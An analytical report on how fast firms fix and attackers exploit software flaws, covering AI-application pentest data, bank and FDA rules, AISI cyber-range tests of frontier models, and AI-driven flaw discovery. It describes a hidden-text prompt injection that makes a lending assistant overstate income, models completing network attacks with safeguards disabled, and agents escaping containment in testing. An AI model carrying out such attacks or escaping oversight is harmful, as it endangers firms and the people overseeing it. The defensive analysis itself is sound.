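| Serious AI findings that customers fixed | 21% | 38.4% |
| API findings that customers fixed | Over 75% | 77.3% |
| Time to fix a serious AI finding, if fixed | 19 days | 36 days |

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's partner, the research firm Cyentia Institute, analysed the data. The 2025 report used more than 16,000 tests but described the AI tests only as a "specific subset", so its AI percentages may be based on far fewer findings. Cobalt also benefits if readers conclude that AI applications need more testing.

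CyberCX, another testing company, found severe flaws in half of its 2025 tests of AI systems, about double the rate for web applications, one of its directors told IT Brief UK. Across all of its assessments that year, the figure was 29% (Mitchell, 2026, *CyberCX report finds 29% of tests exposed severe flaws*). These figures are the share of tests that found at least one severe flaw, whereas Cobalt's 32% is a share of findings. They also do not cover how many of the flaws customers fixed.

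Cobalt argues that the rise from 19 to 36 days is a good sign, because customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have now moved on to harder ones. The numbers are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. If both figures are medians, customers had fixed about 10.5% of all serious AI findings after 19 days in the 2025 data, and about 19% after 36 days in the 2026 data. We would need both shares after the same number of days to tell whether customers had become faster or slower. The two figures may also not be comparable, since the 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean and the 2026 post calls it a median.

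Both figures also exclude unfixed flaws, which were the majority in both years. Cobalt's half-life is a better measure because it is a median that includes findings still open. For high-risk findings of every kind, the half-life is 10 days for the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days for the slowest. Fewer than half of the AI findings have been fixed, so by a simple count they have no half-life yet.

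When customers do fix an AI flaw, they seem to take about as long as they do for other flaws. The median organisation takes 39 days to fix high-risk findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics 2026 State of Pentesting Report*. The large difference is in how many AI flaws customers fix.

In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes unfixed AI flaws largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. This is probably part of the explanation, but Cobalt's data suggest other causes. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, two old web flaws, together made up 29% of the AI findings in 2024, and a firm can fix both in its own code or get its supplier to do so. Prompt injection had risen to 37.6% of findings in the 2026 data, apparently on the same measure. If dependence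 on model providers were the main obstacle, this rise should have lowered the share of flaws fixed, but that share nearly doubled.

The 2025 report offers several other explanations, including a lack of expertise and pressure to release AI features quickly. The age of the findings may also matter. Cobalt began testing AI applications only in 2022, so if its API findings go back further, customers have had longer to fix them.

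### What regulation adds

When a bank changes a model that affects lending, people who did not build the model normally have to check it again before the bank relies on it. The Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator set out this practice, called model validation, in 2011 guidance. If the bank decides the change is material, the validators test the new version against the old one, look for cases where the new version does worse, and approve it, reject it or limit its use.

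A library patch usually needs only ordinary software testing, so a bank may repair the code around a model within days but take weeks to validate and replace the model. Validation can catch harmful side effects of retraining. For example, a model retrained to distrust text in documents might also ignore an applicant's genuine explanation for a missed payment. But the delay gives banks a reason to prefer filters and narrower permissions, which they can often introduce without validating a new model.

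Makers of AI medical devices can get some changes approved in advance. The 2022 law that requires them to plan for security patches also lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The maker can then release an update that follows the plan without applying to the FDA again.

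Suppose a program that flags suspicious scans misses tumours when someone has subtly altered the image. If the plan allows retraining on altered images, and the new version passes the plan's tests, the maker can release it at once. If the plan doesn't cover this, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker needs a new FDA review. The agency's target for the most common type of review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Makers can't list a flaw that nobody has found yet, so they would do well to have the plan cover retraining against attacks in general. Patches that only improve security and don't otherwise affect the device generally need no new review.

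No published dataset compares how quickly regulated and unregulated firms fix flaws in AI software. The 2025 Cobalt report has a section on serious AI flaws by industry, but its industry figures must cover software of all kinds, because they are all below 20% while the average for AI findings is 32%. Those figures, which put financial services among the lowest at 11.2%, also count the flaws testers found rather than the repairs.

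Survey evidence on this is weak. In the 2026 survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of leaders believed their organisation consistently met its own repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the repairs agreed. The 2025 survey found that 57% of respondents in financial services hosted AI models internally, compared with 36% overall, which would give banks more control over the model layer. However, the sector groups may be very small, since the published percentages for education are 33%, 67% and 100%, which is consistent with three respondents.

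### Example: a bank's lending assistant

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to read loan applicants' payslips and draft a recommendation for a loan officer. The model runs on a provider's servers. The bank learns on the same day that the library it uses to extract text from PDFs lets a malicious file run code, and that white text on a white background can make the model overstate an applicant's income. The hidden text has this effect in 96 of 800 test payslips.

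| Day | Library flaw | Hidden-text flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patch available | 12% of test attacks succeed |
| 1 | Bank moves PDF processing to an isolated machine | Officers start checking every income figure against the visible payslip |
| 4 | Bank installs the patch and confirms that no old copies remain | No change |
| 10 | Closed | A filter for invisible text cuts the success rate to 4% |
| 25 | Closed | The provider releases an updated model |
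| 50 | Closed | Validators approve the updated model, and 3 of 800 test attacks succeed |

The two repairs affect each other. The new library may extract text differently, which would change what the model reads, so the bank should run some past applications through the assistant before installing the patch. The validators do a larger version of this check on the updated model, comparing its income figures and recommendations with the old model's and looking for groups of applicants who now do worse.

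The time to remediate the library flaw is four days. The hidden-text flaw has a remediation date only if the bank decided beforehand what attack success rate it would accept. Three successes in 800 attempts give a 95% upper confidence limit just under 1%, so a bank that had set its limit at 1% could close the case on day 50. It should still keep the officers' income check, because at the measured rate a fraud ring that submits 200 altered payslips has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past the model.

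## How soon is a new flaw exploited, and what has AI changed?

About three in ten exploited flaws are already under attack by the day they are disclosed. Published averages for time to exploit in 2025 range from 44 days after disclosure to 7 days before the patch, mainly because they treat zero-days differently. About nine-tenths of the fall in these averages came before 2025, at a time when AI could do little of an attacker's work.

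AI systems have since become far more capable. In tests published in December 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Google has caught real attackers using AI to develop exploits, though it is much less clear how much time this saves them.

### Why the averages disagree

Flashpoint's average time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Flashpoint counts from public disclosure, according to Moody's. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates a mean of −7 days, which it interprets as exploitation before the patch. The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Of the exploited flaws VulnCheck listed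 in 2025, attackers used about 29% on or before the day of disclosure.

An invented example shows how all three can be true. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, and the vendor discloses each one on the day it releases the patch. Attackers start using three of them 300, 70 and 8 days before the patch. They start using the other seven 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 80 and 180 days after it.

| Calculation | Result |
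|---|---|
| Mean of all ten flaws | −7 days |
| Mean of the seven exploited after the patch | 44 days |
| Share exploited on or before the day of disclosure | 30% |
| Median of all ten flaws | 3.5 days |

The mean is negative even though attackers waited for the patch in seven cases out of ten. A zero-day can go unnoticed for most of a year, so a few long ones outweigh many quick attacks on patched flaws. If attackers had used the first flaw for 30 days before the patch instead of 300, the mean would have been +20 days. Exploitation does often come before the patch, but VulnCheck's 29% is better evidence of this than the negative mean, which Kutscher takes to show that it "routinely" does.

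The real datasets also differ in other ways. Moody's says Flashpoint's average covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. If that average leaves out flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, this would explain much of the gap between 44 days and −7. Google's analysts also closely follow espionage groups, which make heavy use of zero-days in VPN gateways and routers.

All three figures depend on the first known attack, and investigators sometimes find an earlier one. In September 2025, extortionists emailed customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for running a company, and claimed to have stolen their data. Mandiant then found evidence that attackers had been exploiting the software since at least August. Better investigation lowers the average even if attackers get no faster.

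Recent years can also look faster because analysts have had less time to observe them. Suppose that, in every year's group of flaws, attackers first exploit five of them 10, 50, 90, 800 and 1,500 days after disclosure. An analyst looking back after five years would count all five and get a mean of 490 days, but after one year would count only the first three and get 50. If Flashpoint groups flaws by disclosure year, this effect must account for some of the fall from 745 days to 44, because no flaw disclosed in 2025 could have gone 745 days before its first attack by February 2026, when Flashpoint published.

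Analysts could avoid both problems by reporting the share of each year's new flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 30 days of disclosure. They would then observe every flaw for the same length of time, and one very old zero-day would count no more than any other.

### What the averages mean for a firm

Moody's compares Flashpoint's figure of 44 days with its own median of 87 days for repairs, and concludes that attackers take weeks to exploit a flaw while defenders take months to fix it. The conclusion is probably right, but a firm that cut its repair time to 44 days would still patch most exploited flaws too late. In the invented example, patching every flaw on day 44 would fix only two out of ten before the first attack. Patching on day 3, the shortest federal deadline, would fix five in time.

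A patch can still protect a firm after attackers have started exploiting the flaw. Time to exploit ends with the first known victim anywhere in the world, and most firms aren't that victim. In 2025, the three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups used the flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing server, SharePoint, before a patch existed. According to Help Net Security, three more groups began using it after the patches came out in late July. A firm that patched promptly would have kept out those three, unless an attacker had already got in.

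The averages also cover only flaws that attackers exploit. At the KEV catalogue's rate of about one in 200, 10,000 new flaws would include about 50 of these. Applying VulnCheck's share, attackers would already be using about 15 of the 50 by the day of disclosure and would start using the other 35 later. This estimate is rough because VulnCheck and CISA keep separate lists of exploited flaws. An average of 44 days, or of −7, doesn't apply to the remaining 9,950 flaws, most of which attackers will probably never exploit.

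### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps from first access to the end, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack.

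AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of the longest cybersecurity task it can complete reliably, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

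A newer version of Mythos Preview had by then completed all of AISI's ranges, so the institute built harder ones. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a path that nobody intended.

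Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No figure | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

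The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards that block misuse in the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same kind of calculation that applies to prompt-injection tests. More important, all the runs attacked one network, Zero Energy. The repeated successes show that the result there was not a fluke, but a real bank's network might be easier or harder.

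The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. The model scored 52% on evasion exercises, compared with 51% for its predecessor, and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

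Irregular and AISI may mean different things by a hardened target. The evasion score also suggests caution, because GPT-6 Astra got much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding notice. That weakness doesn't affect its results on a range without defenders, but in a real company, staff who notice the intruder can cut it off before it finishes.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second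 criterion, since it is a simulated network rather than many real critical systems.

These tests show that a model can work through an attack in hours for the price of a hotel room, but none of them measures time to exploit. Timing on a range starts when the model first gets access to the network, not when a vendor discloses or patches a flaw, so the results don't show how soon after a patch the same model could have a working exploit.

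### How long before anyone can download the same capability?

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor the users of their models, block requests and close accounts. No developer can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, modify and run it privately. AISI therefore treats the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones as time for defenders to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released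 almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on only a few ranges.

The open-weight models were cheaper too. A run of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which made the least progress.

The latest estimate, from 8 December 2026, is that the gap has "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November, so the lag is four or five months.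 *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

Even with a stable gap, freely available models keep getting more dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model that can complete Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the largest jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 within the usual lag, so there is less reason to expect a long delay.

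### What real attackers have done with AI

Attackers used AI in 2025, but its role was minor. Mandiant investigated a program that steals passwords and keys and checks whether the victim's machine has AI tools installed. If it does, the program uses them to search for useful files. Other malware queried a language model while running, to help it avoid detection. Still, Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

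FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share threat information, took a similar view after AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* found no clear evidence yet that AI could consistently carry out large attacks by itself on well-defended organisations. FS-ISAC expected the near-term risk to fall on organisations with weak security, partly because AISI had tested the model only on weakly defended systems with little monitoring. Zero Energy has since made this somewhat less reassuring, though it also had no active defenders.

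In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. The group planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch.

The reason the plan failed is less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, and both explanations could be true. Either way, AI seems to have helped with the part that used to take the most skill, and the criminals may have made mistakes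 in the rest.

By October, Moody's still knew of no publicly documented attack campaign on the scale of what AI agents had done in developers' own tests. Poireault reports that Moody's cited cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which developers failed to contain agents during testing. Moody's saw the high cost of computing and restricted access to the best models as barriers to fully autonomous attacks, but probably temporary ones.

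They appear to be weakening already, based on AISI's December figures. The computing for a successful attack cost $42 or $168, which is little compared with a ransom or the cost of a skilled criminal's time. Those attacks were run on a cyber range, and a criminal would also pay for failed attempts and for choosing targets. Access is still a barrier for the very best models, but not for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

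Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the following month on 16 November, describes a more serious development: attackers are moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that, in at least one case, a framework turned flaws into working attacks by itself and used them against real targets. Both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting AI across their operations, and some use such frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

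This case is later and stronger than any that FS-ISAC or Moody's had available. It shows that attackers have used autonomous exploitation outside the laboratory, but not that they have run a large campaign without people. There may be more cases than those known, because an exploit written with AI can look the same as one written by hand, and Google can report only what it detects.

### How much of the shortening came before capable AI?

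About 90% of the fall in time to exploit had happened by 2024, before any model could complete even AISI's weakly defended range. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, 64 of them by 2024. Flashpoint's average fell by 701 days between 2020 and 2025, 630 of them by 2024.

Attackers also had ways to get faster without AI. Flashpoint's researchers think that attackers increasingly start from public disclosures instead of developing their own exploit code. Kutscher links the negative mean to growing use of zero-days, and describes espionage groups that target VPN gateways and routers, where firms usually cannot run their normal detection software.

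In proportional terms, however, Flashpoint's average fell faster in 2025, by 62% compared with about 37% a year between 2020 and 2024. AI could explain the difference, but so could the shorter period of observation for recent flaws, which makes the last year in such a series look fastest whatever attackers do. Mandiant also judged that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, which is another reason not to read much into one year's fall.

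Neither series covers 2026, when AI systems became much more capable. Google's counts cover that year up to August, and they show attackers exploiting about two-thirds more flaws per month than in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

The count alone doesn't show that attackers have become faster. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, partly because AI finds more flaws, so attackers had many more to choose from. Attackers had also had only weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in the summer, so the total for January to August will probably rise.

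Greig reported that Google's analysts believe the increase comes from faster attacks rather than more zero-days. If so, any AI effect should appear in the time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes, excluding zero-days. A mean like Mandiant's would be a poor way to detect it. Suppose AI halved the delay for the seven flaws in the invented example that attackers exploited after the patch. The mean for those seven would fall from 44 days to 22, and the mean for all ten from −7 to about −22. The overall mean would fall by the same amount if AI had changed nothing and investigators found that attackers had been using one of the three zero-days for 154 days longer than anyone knew.

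## Can repair keep pace with the number of flaws AI finds?

Microsoft now fixes roughly ten times as many flaws a month as it did a year ago, but open-source maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. For firms that install the fixes, the work has grown less than the number of fixes, because a single update can close hundreds of flaws. Known attacks on Microsoft's products have risen far less than the number of flaws, if they have risen at all.

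### Microsoft's thousand-flaw months

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. October's release fixed more than 1,400 flaws and November's fixed 1,093, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). November's release brought the 2026 total to over 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month. The company credits AI with helping it find and fix so many.

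*Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by the small technology news site KBY Technologies, gives a higher total of 5,552 by 30 November, mainly because it includes flaws that Microsoft published on other days. The number of flaws Microsoft published rose suddenly, from 845 between January and June to 4,707 between July and November.

Some outlets gave a different figure for November. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) counted 1,235 flaws, 142 more than the 1,093 Krebs on Security counted. The larger count probably includes flaws in other companies' software, which Microsoft lists alongside its own and which KBY Technologies left out. About half of Microsoft's 1,093 flaws let an attacker gain extra privileges on a machine, but the larger count includes only one more of that type, so the extra 142 are almost all other types of flaw.

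They are probably not flaws in Google's Chrome browser, because the security company Rapid7 (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had stopped listing those individually. October's release was larger, so 1,235 was not a record.

Counts differ in other months too. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 flaws in the company's own products, while Rapid7 counted 200. These differences hardly matter compared with a tenfold increase.

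Other vendors are also fixing more. Google fixed 213 flaws in a single Chrome release on 3 November, and the business software maker SAP fixed 43 in its largest monthly release ever. But newly found flaws account for only part of the growth in the CVE register. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* cites an analysis by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, which partly attributes this year's surge to VulnCheck assigning CVE numbers to a backlog of older flaws.

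### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source groups access to the Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can check only a small part of this work because, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without reporting them publicly.

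Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software that it scans itself. The table uses the latest ones, from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of those found |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of those found |
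| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The 94% is weak evidence about the 31,590 findings that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. The program prioritises flaws that look critical or high-severity, so the rest may contain more false alarms. The confirmed findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

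Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step. To bypass it, a new service called OSS Scanner sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers, who have to review them because they may contain false positives.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed". The higher figure is a better measure of repair because it also includes flaws that maintainers released patches for without replying to Anthropic.

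VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

Still, 12% is low, though it is an early figure because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days before. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596 reported flaws), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Banks that use the affected programs can't install patches for these flaws until someone writes them.

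### How curl's maintainers coped

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented what AI did to the project's security work, and the problem changed completely within a year.

At first the reports were mostly wrong. From April 2019, curl paid a bounty for each real vulnerability reported, spending over $100,000 on 87 of them. More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted flaws that AI had invented. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit such reports, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on daniel.haxx.se. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, according to an estimate in an earlier post on the same site.

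Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented flaws had practically disappeared by spring. Reports kept coming, though, and were now usually accurate. In October curl received about 10 a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Even if only three people spent half an hour each on every report, 10 reports would take 15 hours of work a day, and most of curl's security team have other jobs.

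Accurate reports are harder to deal with, because the team can't dismiss them after a quick look. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

One report was completely wrong and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described something that needed fixing, close to Anthropic's figure of 94%. Anthropic and curl disagree mainly about how many of the real bugs are security flaws. Curl's team had dealt with about 30 of the 41 within two weeks, which is fast, but Stenberg may leave the program if the findings remain this trivial.

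Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but considers it acceptable because they "are not terrible". That is true of each flaw by itself, but Atkinson points out that Mythos is unusually good at combining several minor flaws into one serious attack, which makes it riskier to publish them before fixing them.

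### A queue that grows by 50 a month

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100 a month.

Suppose a team closes 100 items a month and 150 arrive. If it starts with no backlog, then after *t* months it has

(150 − 100) × *t* = 50*t* items waiting.

After a year the backlog is 600. If the team works in order of arrival, a new item waits six months, even though the work itself may take only an hour. The backlog stops growing only if the team closes more items a month or fewer arrive. If the team doubled its capacity to 200 a month at that point, it would still need another year to clear the backlog.

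A growing backlog isn't necessarily dangerous. If only 20 of the 150 new items are urgent, the team can fix those first, and the backlog will contain only items that can wait. This is how CISA's new deadlines are meant to work.

But someone has to find out which 20 are urgent. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides, Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick. Suppose an assessment takes four hours, a fix takes one, and the team has 500 hours a month. That is enough to assess and fix 100 reports. If 150 arrive each month, assessing them all would take 600 hours, so a team that assessed everything first would have no time left for fixes.

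The US National Vulnerability Database has already had to stop assessing every flaw. Its analysts add details such as severity scores to CVE entries. In 2025 they did this for nearly 42,000 entries, about 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new entries were added to the CVE list. Since 15 April 2026 they have prioritised flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or that affect software used by the federal government or other critical software. Other flaws stay in the database with no scheduled date for adding these details, so firms have to do more of the assessment themselves.

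### One update can close hundreds of flaws

The queue model treats every flaw as a separate job. This suits curl's maintainers, who must examine each report, but not a bank that installs Microsoft's updates.

Microsoft's release note for November listed 1,094 flaws, including 726 in Windows and 174 in Office (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). A single cumulative update installs all the Windows fixes that apply to a machine. The bank tests that update on a few computers, schedules a restart and sends it to the rest, much as it would if the update fixed only 70 flaws.

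The extra work is in testing and deployment. An update that changes more code has more chances to break something, and the bank can't install only the urgent fixes. If one change stops its payroll program from working, the bank has to delay the whole update or work around the problem.

The number of separate updates is therefore a better measure of a firm's workload than the number of flaws. A week after the Chrome release that fixed 213 flaws, Google issued another that fixed nine. A firm had to deploy both, and the smaller update was more urgent because one of its nine flaws was a zero-day.

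Cumulative updates also help less with the products attackers favour. KBY Technologies notes that firms patch servers such as SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server separately from Windows, often by hand. In the Krebs article, Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti estimates that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in edge devices and in tools for managing computers remotely. Roughly 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar software that firms can update continuously.

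FIRST concluded in June that firms should not need to hire staff in proportion to the CVE count. Only about 7% of the year's flaws were in the KEV catalogue or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%, and the number needing prompt attention had stayed almost flat. It reached this conclusion before Microsoft's totals jumped in July. Atkinson largely accepts the argument but concludes from it that the scarce skill is identifying that 7%.

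### Have attackers used the extra flaws?

KBY Technologies found that by the end of November 2026, Microsoft had marked 21 of that year's flaws as exploited, compared with 23 a year earlier. KBY concludes that exploitation has not risen with the number of flaws. Its count matches other reports for the months they both cover. Rapid7 knew of no exploited flaws in June's release, CyberScoop reported two in September's, and Otto reported one in November's.

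Most of the extra flaws, however, appeared after June, which the comparison between whole years doesn't show. The table shows totals of KBY Technologies' monthly figures.

| Period | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Exploited, 2025 | Exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July to November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 23 | 21 |

Eight flaws were exploited from July to November 2026, up from four in the same months a year earlier. These numbers are too small to establish a rise, because even if the underlying rate had been the same in both years, at least eight of the 12 would fall in 2026 about one time in five by chance. But they do rule out the worst case, in which exploitation grew as fast as the number of flaws and about 31 were exploited in 2026.

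CISA's catalogue also shows little change. KBY Technologies counted 41 Microsoft flaws that CISA added between January and November, compared with 38 in the same months of 2025. Goettl reports 217 additions across all vendors by 10 November, or about 21 a month. Moody's reported 20 a month for 2025.

Google's analysts, by contrast, found about two-thirds more exploited flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025. CISA adds both old and new flaws to its list, so a drop in old ones could offset a rise in new ones and keep its total flat. There is good evidence that attackers' use of flaws has not grown in proportion to the supply, but it is unclear whether it has grown at all.

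The figures could still rise, because attackers have had at most five months to work on 85% of Microsoft's 2026 flaws, and Microsoft's label may miss attacks that begin after the patch comes out. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, told readers not to take the low number of zero-days as a fall in exploitation. Otto reports that Childs thinks attackers are changing methods because AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret.

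### Who benefits when defenders find a flaw first?

Attackers can't use a flaw against customers who have installed the vendor's fix. This is the main argument for using AI to search for flaws, and it is strongest if attackers would otherwise have found the same ones. Stenberg thinks they might have, because somebody else with a capable model would probably have reported the same bugs if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for a scan.

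The argument is weaker for flaws that attackers would never have found on their own. Attackers can learn from the patch where to look, so a firm that installs the patch late may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

An invented example shows how the balance depends on patching speed. Suppose a product contains 100 unknown flaws. If nobody searches for them, attackers find two and use each for 180 days before the vendor notices and releases a patch. If AI finds all 100 first, the vendor releases patches at once, but attackers study the patches and have working exploits for some of the flaws ten days later. The table counts flaw-days, the number of days a firm is exposed to each flaw that attackers are using, added up over all the flaws.

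| Firm installs patches after | No AI search | AI search, attackers exploit 5 patched flaws | AI search, attackers exploit 10 patched flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| 43 days | 446 | 165 | 330 |
| 87 days | 534 | 385 | 770 |

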